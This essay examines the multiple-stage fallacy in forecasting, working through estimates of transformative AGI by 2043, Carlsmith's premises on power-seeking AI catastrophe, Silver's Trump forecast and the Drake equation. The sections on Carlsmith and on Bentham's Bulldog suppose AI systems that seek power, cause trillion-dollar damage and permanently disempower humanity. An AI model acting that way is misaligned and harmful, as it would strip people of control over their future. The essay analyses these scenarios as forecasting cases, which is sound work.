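This defence works, but it means that judging the derailment numbers requires a view on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If a war delays AGI by five years, a 75% chance of missing the deadline implies that in three-quarters of the cases where AGI would otherwise have arrived by 2043, it would have arrived in the final five years. That may be reasonable for someone who thinks AGI will arrive just before the deadline if it meets it at all. If we change the example so that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving in 2042, the risk of derailment by the same war falls from 15% to 6%. A reader who thinks the technical steps will go quickly therefore can't change the numbers for those steps without also revising the 70% for war.

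Christiano also complained that a forecast listing things that might slow AGI down should list things that might speed it up, and the authors' clarification didn't answer this. He thought disruptions slow technology more often than they speed it up, but that they also tend to raise very small probabilities because they make the future more uncertain.

### Other ways to get there

One commenter turned this complaint into a calculation. He proposed three events that might "rerail" AGI, meaning push it back on course to arrive by 2043 when it would otherwise have been late. They were an international race like the one for nuclear weapons, an expensive AGI that made scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that poured money into AI. He gave each a 5% chance of succeeding, so the chance that at least one did was 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. On the paper's numbers, AGI has about a 1% chance of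 being on course and a 38% chance of then avoiding derailment. Adding the two ways to make the deadline gives

(1% × 38%) + (99% × 14%) ≈ 14%.

This is more than 30 times the paper's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the 99% of worlds counted as failures in the original product. Even if each event has only a 1% chance of putting AGI back on track, the total is about 3%.

Sanders thought this was a great comment. He said that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't explicitly given those scenarios any probability, and that doing so would be "very reasonable" and lead to much higher numbers. But the commenter had already noticed a weakness in his own argument. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer think that worlds that make the deadline tend to make it narrowly, while worlds that miss it often miss by decades, so a five-year delay would lower the probability more than a five-year speedup would raise it. The 5%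 figures were also no better supported than the guesses they corrected.

The general rule is to divide the future into paths that can't both happen and that between them cover every possibility. For two paths,

P(AGI) = P(path 1) × P(AGI given path 1) + P(path 2) × P(AGI given path 2)

and each further path adds another term. Maria's journey to the wedding works the same way. Her chance of getting there by train and taxi was 54%. If her brother can rescue her half the time when that plan fails, her chance of arriving on time is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.77. No change to the probabilities for her trains or her taxi would be a sensible way to represent her brother's car.

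Christiano thought the most important path was one where AI automates research before physical work. People can do research and development after about twenty years of experience. An AI that learned as much from the same experience but ran ten times faster would need two years, and it could do the work without a robot body. Automated researchers could then help design the chips and robots that the rest of the economy needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of research being automated early, that transformative AGI by 2043 would then have a 20% chance, and that its chance otherwise is the paper's 0.4%. The total is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.004, or about 6.3%, of which 6 percentage points come from the path where research is automated early.

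Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can fairly reply that they wrote their steps to be generic. If automated researchers invent cheap robots in 2039, then cheap robots exist by 2043 and the step has happened. The research-first path goes through the same ten events faster, so the ten-step product can still be correct. But then the 60% for robots has to be an average over worlds with and without automated researchers, weighted by how likely each is once the earlier steps have happened. Estimating the two cases separately is far easier than working out that average in your head.

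Sanders also doubted that automated research would speed things up so much. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, which he thought had about 400 employees, the company would have the output of about 800, which he didn't find path-breaking. He said millions of clever people were already available to work on AI, and companies chose not to pay for them. Even if research labour were free, he said, its output would depend on how many chips the researchers had for experiments. Another commenter replied that a human-level AGI would be worth far more than a human hire, since it could work around the clock and its owners could copy it at will. Sanders suggested that his biggest disagreement with Christiano was about how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed.

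### The mirror error

A forecaster can also use alternative paths to make almost anything look likely. Suppose she lists ten independent ways for AGI to arrive by 2043 and gives each a 20% chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If each path really has a 5% chance, the total should be about 40%.

She has committed the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse by multiplying ten moderate probabilities that a path will fail, getting 11%, and concluding that failure is unlikely. The paths may also depend on the same thing, such as cheap chips, so that one shortage could block them all. In the extreme case where all ten succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is only 20%. The rerailing calculation can be misused in the same way. With twenty rerailing events at 5% each, it would put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 64%.

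People seldom write this calculation out. They are more likely to say only that something could happen in many ways, which makes the mistake harder to catch than in a table of ten numbers.

### Where to divide

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report in 2021 on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. One version of his argument has three premises: that it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power; that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still be tempted to use; and that dangerous systems, once in use, take power from humanity on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith's probabilities for the three premises multiply to about 5%.

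Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the same three premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. These multiply to 77%, so a conjunctive argument can produce a high number if the person making it believes each premise. Soares thought 77% was probably too low, partly because he hadn't properly corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen without all three premises being true. Carlsmith suggested some ways this could happen in his replies. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity, or people might fail to make AI safe even if doing so turned out to be easy.

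Parts of this argument really are conjunctive. A system must be possible to build before anyone can release it, so the first premise belongs in the product however the catastrophe happens. The second premise is needed only on some routes to catastrophe, as the example of an accidental release shows. Carlsmith described his 5% as the probability of catastrophe "from scenarios where all three premises are true", so the probability of catastrophe from other scenarios can be added to it.

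## Do many moderate guesses force a low answer?

Even if every step a forecaster lists is necessary, the product of her probabilities can be much too low. Her estimates might be too pessimistic, or each might be fair for its step considered alone but too low given that the earlier steps succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks people make these mistakes so reliably that nobody should forecast this way.

### Trump's six stages

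In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president, from an early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party's convention. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%.

When Yudkowsky discussed this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. By Silver's estimates, he had a 50% chance of passing each of the two remaining stages, and so a 25% chance of the nomination.

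Yudkowsky blames three habits for the low answers. People use overall probabilities where they need conditional ones, and even those who know the difference adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes your mind less than watching him do it. People also overlook alternative paths to the outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look improbable, even when readers fill in the numbers themselves. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

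To match the market, a forecaster would have had to assign about 90% to one remaining stage and 80% to the other. Yudkowsky points out how overconfident these estimates would have sounded without a market supporting them, especially to people who had read that events they call 90% likely usually happen less than 90% of the time.

Correcting the last two stages wouldn't have made Trump the favourite in August 2015. With 50% for each of the first four stages and 74% for the last two combined, his chance comes to 4.6%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on Yudkowsky's idea, accepts that a low number may have been reasonable at the time and criticizes only the two later conditionals. It also notes that the sixth stage never took place, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight.

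The comparison with the market is slightly unfair to Silver. His 25% had to cover every way of passing four stages, including passing them narrowly, while traders in the market knew how well Trump had actually done. But the gap between 25% and 74% is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) gives another reason to doubt the 2%. Trump was one of 17 candidates, and all of them had to attract attention, withstand scrutiny and collect delegates. If the same reasoning gave each of them 2%, their chances would total only 34%, but they should total 100% because somebody had to win. An equal share would be about 6%, and Trump was ahead in the polls. The Bar-Yams think the main error was ignoring how the stages depend on each other. Whatever helps a candidate win one stage tends to help in the next, and winning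 also brings momentum.

According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver admitted to "a big mistake", which he thought was mostly relying on educated guesses instead of building a statistical model. He also thought there were too few past nominations to justify such a low number, and warned that a single event is a poor test of a probability. His explanation differs from Yudkowsky's but is compatible with it, since a good model might have captured some of the dependence between stages.

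### One in 2ⁿ

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues, as a rule of thumb, that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps, 1.6% for six and 0.1% for ten. If he is right, the number of steps largely determines the answer, whatever the subject.

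Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% is fairly close to the figure for ten steps, but partly by coincidence. Their five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, about a third of what five coin tosses would give, mostly because of the 16% for running costs, which they didn't choose by settling for a number near the middle. Their other five steps multiply to 38%, about twelve times what five coin tosses would give.

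Soares also tried the method on himself. He had got 77% from three premises, and he guessed that the longer version of Carlsmith's argument, with six, would give him a lower number. He then filled in 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His answer fell by eight percentage points even though he was watching for the effect and treated two of the premises as certain.

This was one person's quick exercise, and he expected the result before he started. Carlsmith's own estimates show no such drop. He got about 5% with both three premises and six, whereas assigning 50% to every premise would make the six-premise answer eight times lower. He may have chosen one set of numbers to match the other, but that would still show that a forecaster can notice the effect and correct for it.

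Soares suggests checking an estimate by listing the things that must all happen for the opposite outcome, then seeing whether the two products can be reconciled. In his example, which uses numbers he doesn't endorse, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem of making AI safe is fairly easy (75%), and researchers take safety seriously and are good at it (60%). These multiply to 22.5%, which would make catastrophe much more likely than survival.

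Suppose AGI fails to arrive by 2043 only if computing stays expensive, nobody finds a much more efficient design, and AI does little to speed up its own development. If we make up a probability of 70% for each condition, the product is 34%, which leaves a 66% chance of AGI by 2043. Each 70% looks as moderate as most of the numbers in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table, but the result is more than 150 times their estimate.

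Carlsmith objected that the three conditions on Soares's list aren't all necessary, since humanity might survive even with less than 20 years to prepare. The same objection applies to this list. Even if computing becomes cheap, AGI might miss the deadline because robots cost too much. The check is useful only if the second list is built as carefully as the first.

### Why the numbers should rise

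Soares thinks worlds that pass the first few stages of a list probably contain some underlying force that helps at every stage. The later conditional probabilities should therefore be higher than if the forecaster considered those stages alone.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. AGI requires five steps. In the fast world each has a 90% chance, in the slow world each has a 30% chance, and within either world the steps are independent. Each step on its own therefore has a 60% chance, and multiplying five 60%s gives 8%. But the correct joint probability is

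½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.295 + 0.001 ≈ 30%.

To get 30% by multiplying, she has to update the chance that she is in a fast world after each success. Out of 100 possible futures, the first step succeeds in 45 of the 50 fast ones and 15 of the 50 slow ones. If it succeeds, the chance that she is in a fast world is 45/60, or 75%. The second step then has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

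| Step | Chance that progress is fast, given earlier successes | Probability of this step | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |

By the fifth step she should be almost certain that progress is fast, and each further step would have a probability close to 90%. Longer lists make the mistake worse. With ten steps, using 60% for every step gives 0.6%, while the correct answer is 17%.

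The example also shows why knowing about conditional probability isn't enough. Suppose she raises each later number, but only half as far as she should. Her product is then 16%, about half the correct answer, even though she could truthfully say that all her probabilities were conditional.

Multiplying the steps' overall probabilities can also give too high an answer if the steps are dependent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect rapid progress towards AGI to bring more regulation and a greater risk of war. Suppose two steps each have a 60% chance overall, but success at the first cuts the chance of the second to 40%. The joint probability is 24%, while multiplying the overall probabilities gives 36%. A forecaster therefore has to consider how each step affects the next, and can't just raise every number.

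One of the paper's numbers, the 16%, seems too low. Sanders said that the first step, inventing the algorithms, covers only those that work with realistic amounts of computing. Yet the calculation behind the 16% gives a 10% chance that an AGI would need as much computing as 100,000 brains or more. On the paper's own estimates, that would have cost at least $25 billion an hour on 2023 chips, which isn't realistic. Success at the first step should rule out that possibility and probably several of the other expensive ones. If we remove the four most expensive of the ten bins and share their probability equally among the rest, the 16% becomes 26%, and the final answer rises from 0.4% to about 0.7%. The probability that industry can supply enough chips and power should rise too. These corrections still leave the forecast far below 10%.

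Another kind of common cause is harder to put in a table. Carlsmith told Soares that he saw little connection in the world between how soon AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. But he could see a connection through the person making the predictions, since somebody like Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. If Yudkowsky's first few predictions came true, we should trust him more on the rest, even if the subjects are unrelated.

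The same applies to someone sceptical about AGI. If algorithms and fast learning both arrive when she expected neither, she has reason to distrust her judgement about robots as well. She may find it very hard to estimate the probability for robots in that case, because she would have to imagine having lost confidence in her way of thinking about AI without knowing what she would think instead.

### Carlsmith's premises and the superforecasters

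Carlsmith's report is a useful second case because several groups have estimated probabilities for its six premises, though it forecasts the risk of catastrophe, not when AGI will arrive. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities. The results below come from Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it.

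| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands power, at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would be tempted to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
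| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |
| **Stated overall probability** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. He regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to them on it. If we replace their 40% for that premise with his 95%, their product rises to 0.5%.

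The forecasters' stated 1% is about five times the 0.2% they get by multiplying the six steps. The 1% is the median of their latest overall probabilities, and each number above it is the median for that premise. A median of products needn't equal the product of the medians, so the gap isn't direct evidence of the fallacy.

Suppose three people forecast two steps. The first says 20% and 90%, the second says 90% and 20%, and the third says 20% and 20%. Their overall probabilities are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median is 18%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. If the third person had said 90% and 90%, the medians would multiply to 81%, while the median overall probability would still be 18%.

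Multiplying the superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises gave a higher figure than their median overall probability at first, and a lower one later. In September 2022, when 21 of them worked separately, the medians for the premises multiplied to 0.9%, and the median overall probability was 0.3%. They then discussed the questions as a team, and more superforecasters joined. By May 2023, the medians multiplied to 0.2%, and the median overall probability was 1%.

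The survey also asked the superforecasters about the multiple-stage fallacy, specifically whether multiplying their numbers gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given without splitting the question, and in which direction. Their overall probabilities suggest that most simply multiplied. Of the 17 whose answers from September 2022 allow a comparison, 13 gave an overall probability that roughly matched the product of their six numbers, three gave a higher one and one gave a lower one. In the most extreme case, a forecaster gave 5% overall, but their six numbers multiply to 0.007%.

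These answers therefore provide little evidence about whether splitting the question lowered the superforecasters' estimates, because someone who multiplies six numbers and reports the product hasn't made a separate judgement to compare it with.

The superforecasters did give a higher answer with a shorter list. In separate questions, they gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than ten times the product of their probabilities for the six premises. We can't attribute the whole difference to the number of steps, because the extra 130 years must explain some of it and the questions also define the AI systems differently.

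People who used the same list also reached different answers. The experts and other readers who had reviewed Carlsmith's report earlier gave six probabilities each, and the products ranged from 0.00002% to Soares's 69%. The number of premises can't explain that range, because everyone had six. Carlsmith has moved from 5% to more than 10%, according to EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*.

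### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work by listing the things that could go wrong. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman quoted and answered the charges in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

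He said his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote in his original post explained. For example, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed first. He also thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world able to scan it would probably have very cheap computers. He thought scanning and simulation was the only likely route, and gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect a frozen body are so toxic.

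He accepted some of the criticism. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, a mistake he later corrected. He also agreed that it's very hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. But he denied wanting a low answer. He had hoped cryonics would work, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

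A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that Kaufman's care might not have been enough. By Kaufman's estimates, a person had only about a 3% chance of being successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Most of the later problems would then be less likely, including the biggest, that nobody ever develops the technology to extract the information from a frozen brain. Kaufman's list had about 30 events, so he would have had to look for explanations like this many times. The commenter concluded only that Kaufman had probably underestimated some of the conditional probabilities, not that his answer was wildly wrong.

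Kaufman's main argument for the method is that it makes people think through the steps. This helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go more smoothly than similar projects usually do. Someone who pictures AGI as a clever program may not think about robot factories or power stations until they see them on a list. Their holistic estimate could then be too high, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps would correct it.

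He also thought two supposed failures, one of which was his own disputed cryonics estimate, were too few to discredit a method. He asked for more examples, good and bad, and offered one from business. Companies often predict how many people will buy something by estimating how many will reach each step towards a purchase, a sequence called a conversion funnel. He said these estimates do much better than guessing the final number directly.

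Funnels are a weak guide to AGI, though, because nobody can count how often cheap robots follow the invention of AGI algorithms. A company can count how many visitors put a product in their basket and how many of those go on to pay. The second count includes only people who passed the first step, so it gives a conditional frequency without anyone having to imagine a surprising outcome.

The word "fallacy" can mislead, since multiplying the right conditional probabilities is valid however many there are. Overlooked paths may also be a smaller part of the problem than the name suggests. Carlsmith thought his premises left out some routes to catastrophe, but he doubted that those routes accounted for more than half of the total probability. If he is right, including them would at most double his answer. Failing to update had a larger effect in the example with fast and slow worlds, making the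 answer nearly four times too low with five steps and almost thirty times too low with ten.

But an invented example can't show how often or how badly real forecasters make this mistake. To show that the probabilities they get by multiplying are systematically too low, critics would need a large set of such forecasts and their outcomes, including the ones that turned out well. Silver's forecast may not be typical, because it became famous for failing.

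### The same argument in 2026

Ten years after Yudkowsky named the fallacy, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a five-stage argument in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the danger of superintelligent AI. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligence, a 30% chance that current training methods fail to make it safe, and a 30% chance that better methods fail too. He put the chance that no early scare leads people to shut it down at 40%, and the chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone at 80%. These multiply to 2.6%, which he considered alarmingly high.

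He had anticipated the objection. He wrote that he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities an argument depends on. He thought Silver's case was different because if Trump won the first three stages, he would very likely win the rest, whereas an AI that got past several safeguards might still be stopped by the next one.

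Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but thought saying "I'm conditioning" didn't make the numbers right. He objected most to the blogger's suggestion of taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging a step by how uncertain such things usually are and ignoring its details. He pointed out that this could also make doom look likely. Someone could give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, since 99% sounds reasonable for a year like 2093 that nobody knows much about. Multiplying those probabilities would give humanity a 37% chance of surviving all hundred years.

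Harms also misread the second of the five stages, as he later acknowledged. He thought it was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, and argued that developers might not use it for superintelligence. A commenter suggested that the blogger had used "RLHF" as shorthand for current methods in general, and Harms conceded that much of his criticism of that stage might then fail. He and the blogger may have been judging different events at that stage.

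A common cause seems most likely for the two 30% guesses about safety methods failing. Current methods might fail because making AI safe is much harder than people thought, which would make better methods more likely to fail too. If the second 30% should have been 60%, the risk would double from 2.6% to 5.2%. Bentham's Bulldog may already have allowed for this, and might otherwise have given the second number as 15%. We can't tell from the five numbers, because someone who made no adjustment could have chosen the same ones.

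## How precise can a product of guesses be?

Even if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed the right ten steps and made every probability properly conditional, their 0.4% would contain the errors in ten guesses. An error here is the gap between the probability a forecaster writes down and the one she would settle on given unlimited time to think about the same evidence.

*Judgmental Decomposition*, a paper about estimating quantities by multiplying their parts, gives an example with two factors. If both estimates are 20% too high, the product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low.

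Logarithms make this easier to follow with ten factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The natural logarithms of the ten probabilities range from −1.83 for the 16% to −0.05 for the 95%, and they add up to −5.52, the logarithm of 0.4%. Multiplying a probability by 1.35 adds about 0.3 to its logarithm, and dividing by 1.35 subtracts about 0.3. The error in the product's logarithm is the sum of the errors in the ten factors' logarithms.

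### Ten separate errors

Suppose the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.3. A typical error in one of the 60%s would then mean that the forecaster should have written 44% or 81%. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of how many there are:

0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95

A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, which is 1.56 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 4.8. Dividing and multiplying 0.4% by 4.8 gives a range from about 0.08% to 1.9%. If all ten errors had pointed the same way, they would have added up to 3, a factor of 20.

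The error of 0.3 is only an assumption. It is too large for the 95% estimate, since multiplying that by 1.35 gives a probability above 100%, and it may be too small for the 16% estimate. Reasonable variations in method gave between 14% and 25% for that step, which fits an error of about 0.3, but using Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing power raised it to 66%, an error of 1.4. Doubling every error to 0.6 widens the product's range to between 0.02% and 9%.

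### One error made ten times

The same two people chose all ten probabilities, so a general tendency towards pessimism or optimism could affect every one of them. We can represent this by shifting the log-odds of all ten by the same amount. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and shifting them always gives another probability between 0 and 1. The table shows the effect of shifting them by 1 in either direction.

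| Event by 2043 | Log-odds 1 lower | As published | Log-odds 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| Fast learning | 20% | 40% | 64% |
| Low running costs | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Robots | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| Chips and power | 24% | 46% | 70% |
| No derailment by regulation | 46% | 70% | 86% |
| No AI-caused delay | 77% | 90% | 96% |
| No derailment by war | 46% | 70% | 86% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 77% | 90% | 96% |
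| No derailment by depression | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| **Product** | **0.004%** | **0.4%** | **6.7%** |

The highest product is about 1,600 times the lowest, although few of the numbers in the outer columns would look absurd on their own. Errors of the same size change the product far less when they go in different directions. If the shifts alternate, with the first row going up, the second going down and so on, the product is 0.23%. With the opposite pattern it is 0.12%.

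The errors in a forecast of this sort do seem to lean in the same direction. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave answers so far apart that independent errors would be unlikely to produce them. Reviewers who were more worried than average about one premise were probably more worried about others too.

"0.4%" is therefore too exact, and "less than 1%" is better but still a strong claim. Even with independent errors of 0.3, there is about a one in six chance that the number the authors would reach with unlimited thought is above 1%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* also says that even 3% seems unlikely. A shared shift of 0.65 in log-odds is enough to reach 3%, changing 60% to 74%, 70% to 82% and 16% to 27%. Reaching 10%, the bottom of the contest judges' range, takes a shift of about 1.2, which changes 60% to 83% and 16% to 39%. A reader can find that implausible, but only by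 judging how pessimistic the authors are, which she can't determine from the table of ten numbers.

### When splitting adds noise

Some error is random and would change if the same person answered the question again next month, having forgotten her first answer. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) investigates when splitting a question into parts reduces this error. It models a stated probability as an underlying opinion plus noise. It then derives a formula for the noise in a combined answer, based on the noise in its parts, and compares this with the noise in a direct answer.

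The simplest version of the problem has one background event. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI by 2043 depends on whether chips become much cheaper. She estimates the probability that they do (q), the probability of AGI if they do (a) and the probability of AGI if they don't (b). Her overall answer is qa + (1 − q)b. If her errors are small and independent, the standard rule for combining them gives

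variance of the answer ≈ q² × var(a) + (1 − q)² × var(b) + (a − b)² × var(q)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose q is 50%, and every estimate, including a direct one, has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If a is 60% and b is 40%, the combined answer has a standard deviation of about seven points, so splitting has helped. If a is 90% and b is 10%, it has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so splitting has made things slightly worse. In the first case she averages two noisy opinions and some of the noise cancels. In the second, cheap chips almost settle the question, so most of her error about chips ends up in her answer.

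*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments that tested this kind of splitting on graduate business students, who answered 32 general knowledge questions and later answered them again. Their answers were more consistent and more accurate when they estimated conditional probabilities, which a formula then combined, than when they answered directly.

More background events don't necessarily help. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticized earlier analyses for assuming that people estimate each part equally precisely however many parts there are. That can be impossible. If a forecaster divides the future into 20 scenarios, the scenarios' average probability is 5%, and she can't be ten points too low about a 5% scenario. After letting the precision vary with the number of events, the paper found some cases where splitting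 never helps, some where it always does, and some where it helps only near a particular number of events.

A list of necessary steps is a less favourable case than any of these. There is no AGI without the step, so b is zero, and the forecaster multiplies q by a instead of averaging two opinions. The proportional errors in both q and a affect the answer, and each further step adds another error.

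Evidence about other kinds of splitting can therefore mislead. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, asked people to rate six imaginary jobs twice, two weeks apart, either with a single overall score or by scoring up to twelve features such as pay and location. The more features they scored, the less their ratings changed, although the improvement tapered off and their ranking of the jobs didn't become significantly more consistent. But Cho combined the feature scores by taking a weighted average. Averaging ten equally weighted parts divides a typical error by √10, so errors of 0.3 in the parts become an error of about 0.09 in the result. Multiplying ten parts multiplies the typical proportional error by √10, so 0.3 becomes about 0.95.

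A product can still be less noisy than a direct guess if the direct guess is noisy enough. Here the direct guess would have to vary by more than a factor of about 2.6 in either direction (0.95 on the logarithmic scale). That seems quite possible for very small probabilities, since someone who says 0.4% today might say 0.1% or 1% next month. But a forecaster who is pessimistic today will probably still be pessimistic next month, so repeating the exercise won't reveal that bias. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to this sort of correlated error.

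### Counting aliens

A forecaster can replace each uncertain factor with a range of possible values. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) did this for the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilisations there are in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation remains detectable. Many people put in plausible values, get a large number, and wonder why we haven't detected any. Published estimates span 11 orders of magnitude and seem to depend heavily on whether the estimator is an optimist or a pessimist.

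Sandberg and colleagues show the problem with single values by imagining nine factors that multiply to give the probability of a civilisation arising at a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Someone who uses the average, 0.1, for each gets one in a billion. She should then expect about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if she draws each factor at random from its range, multiplies them and repeats this many times, she gets an empty galaxy about 21% of the time, because several factors sometimes turn out low together.

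Their full model has the same feature. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The average is high because a few of the possible values are enormous, and the model gives a 52% chance that the expected number is below one.

In the simplest case, using ranges would not change the 0.4%. AGI by 2043 is one event, so it should be compared with a single star in the imaginary galaxy. The probability of a civilisation at that star is one in a billion whether we use ranges or averages, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. The ranges matter for the whole galaxy because all 100 billion stars share the same nine unknown factors.

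But ranges do change the probability of a single event if the errors are shared. Suppose a forecaster thinks the three columns of the earlier table are equally likely to be right. Averaging each row barely changes it, and the ten averages still multiply to 0.41%. But the average of the three products is

(0.004% + 0.4% + 6.7%) / 3 ≈ 2.4%

which is six times as high. This is the same arithmetic as in the example with fast and slow worlds, except that the common cause is now the forecaster's own outlook. She doesn't need much self-doubt to lose the claim of "less than 1%". If she gives a 10% chance to the right-hand column and 90% to her original numbers, her probability is just over 1%.

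Ranges also matter when a step's probability depends on whether some quantity passes a threshold, as with the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got 16% because they allowed for AGI needing far less computing than a brain. If they had assumed it needs exactly as much, even a hundredfold improvement in chips would have left AGI costing thousands of dollars an hour, and they would have had to put the probability near zero.

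Ranges can also show which beliefs should change most when evidence arrives. Sandberg and colleagues updated their estimates to account for nobody having detected aliens. Their most uncertain input was the chance of life arising on a suitable planet, and its median fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on how they modelled the search. Their median for how long civilisations last fell by a factor of about two at most.

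### The average or the middle?

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied the Fermi method to a chain of probabilities leading to an AI catastrophe. His best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, but he thought "means are misleading" when the conditional probabilities are so uncertain. He preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

That statement can be true without being a good basis for a bet. Suppose there are ten urns, each holding 1,000 balls. Nine contain one red ball each, and the tenth contains 300. If you pick an urn at random and draw a ball, you will most likely pick an urn with a 0.1% chance of red. But your overall chance of drawing red is 3.1%, the average over all ten urns, and you should use that figure to decide whether to bet on red.

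The spread does matter if you can find out more before deciding. It might be worth looking inside the urn, unless every urn contained exactly 31 red balls. A forecaster who gives both the average and the spread therefore tells us more than one who gives either alone.

### Numbers, words or ranges

Scott Alexander defended giving probabilities even when they are this shaky in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He pointed out that people landing on Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then are both "very unlikely", although the second is far less likely. Space agencies might also act differently if the chance of a Mars landing were 5% rather than 25%, and "unlikely" could mean either. Open Philanthropy similarly advised reviewers of Carlsmith's report, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that even rough probabilities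 were preferable to words like "plausible".

The case for numbers is particularly strong when an argument has many steps, because two people can both call each step "fairly likely" and still disagree widely about the conclusion. With ten steps, the chance of all ten is 0.6% if "fairly likely" means 60% and 35% if it means 90%.

Alexander denied that percentages are falsely precise. He cited findings that events to which superforecasters assign a 23% chance happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%, so rounding would lose information. These findings are good evidence about people with long records on short-term questions, but they give little support to the last digit of a product of ten guesses about 2043. Changing one of those guesses from 60% to 65% would change that digit.

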